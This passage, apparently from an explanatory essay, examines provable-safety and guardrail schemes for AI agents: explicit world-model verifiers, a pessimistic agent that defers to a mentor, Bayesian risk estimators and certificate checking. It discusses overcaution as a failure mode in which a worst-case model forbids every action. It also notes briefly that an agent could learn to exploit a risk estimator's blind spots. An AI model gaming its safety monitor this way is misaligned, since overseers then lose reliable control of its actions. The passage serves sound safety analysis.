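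Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the verifier can take the model's uncertainty into account. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. That may be true, but the AI's model could be one that no human can inspect. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model at least lets others challenge those beliefs. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but the calculated probability can still be wrong if the assumptions are false.

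### When the worst case forbids everything

A broad class of world models includes some absurdly pessimistic ones, such as one where all rewards stop tomorrow whatever the agent does. If the agent keeps that model, every policy will have a worst-case value of zero by tomorrow. Cohen and Hutter's agent then asks the mentor, receives a positive reward and discards the model. Because real rewards are always positive, this happens only finitely often.

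The remedy depends on a mentor who is always available and knows what is safe. In a new situation, the mentor may know no more than the agent, and the theorem does not protect against the mentor's mistakes. A guardrail without a mentor lacks this remedy, as the bandit experiment showed. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest learning from a mentor's harmless behaviour.

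### When nobody can carry out the search

The bandit's ten binary digits gave 1,024 theories, which a computer can check one by one. A hundred digits would give about $10^{30}$. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only for very simple model classes, and hope that better approximations of Bayesian reasoning will preserve the agent's properties.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to sample plausible theories quickly, but warn that finding the set of kept theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. A sampler that misses the most cautious theory underestimates the risk, as does an imperfectly trained adversary. The agent proposing the actions might also learn to find cases that the risk estimator gets wrong.

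The tools that Ammann describes avoid part of this problem by having an AI search for a certificate, such as a function that proves a controller keeps a power grid stable, and a separate small, trusted program verify it. A failed search produces no certificate, which is much safer than producing a bound that is too low. The certificate still covers only the world model and the specification that people gave the checker.
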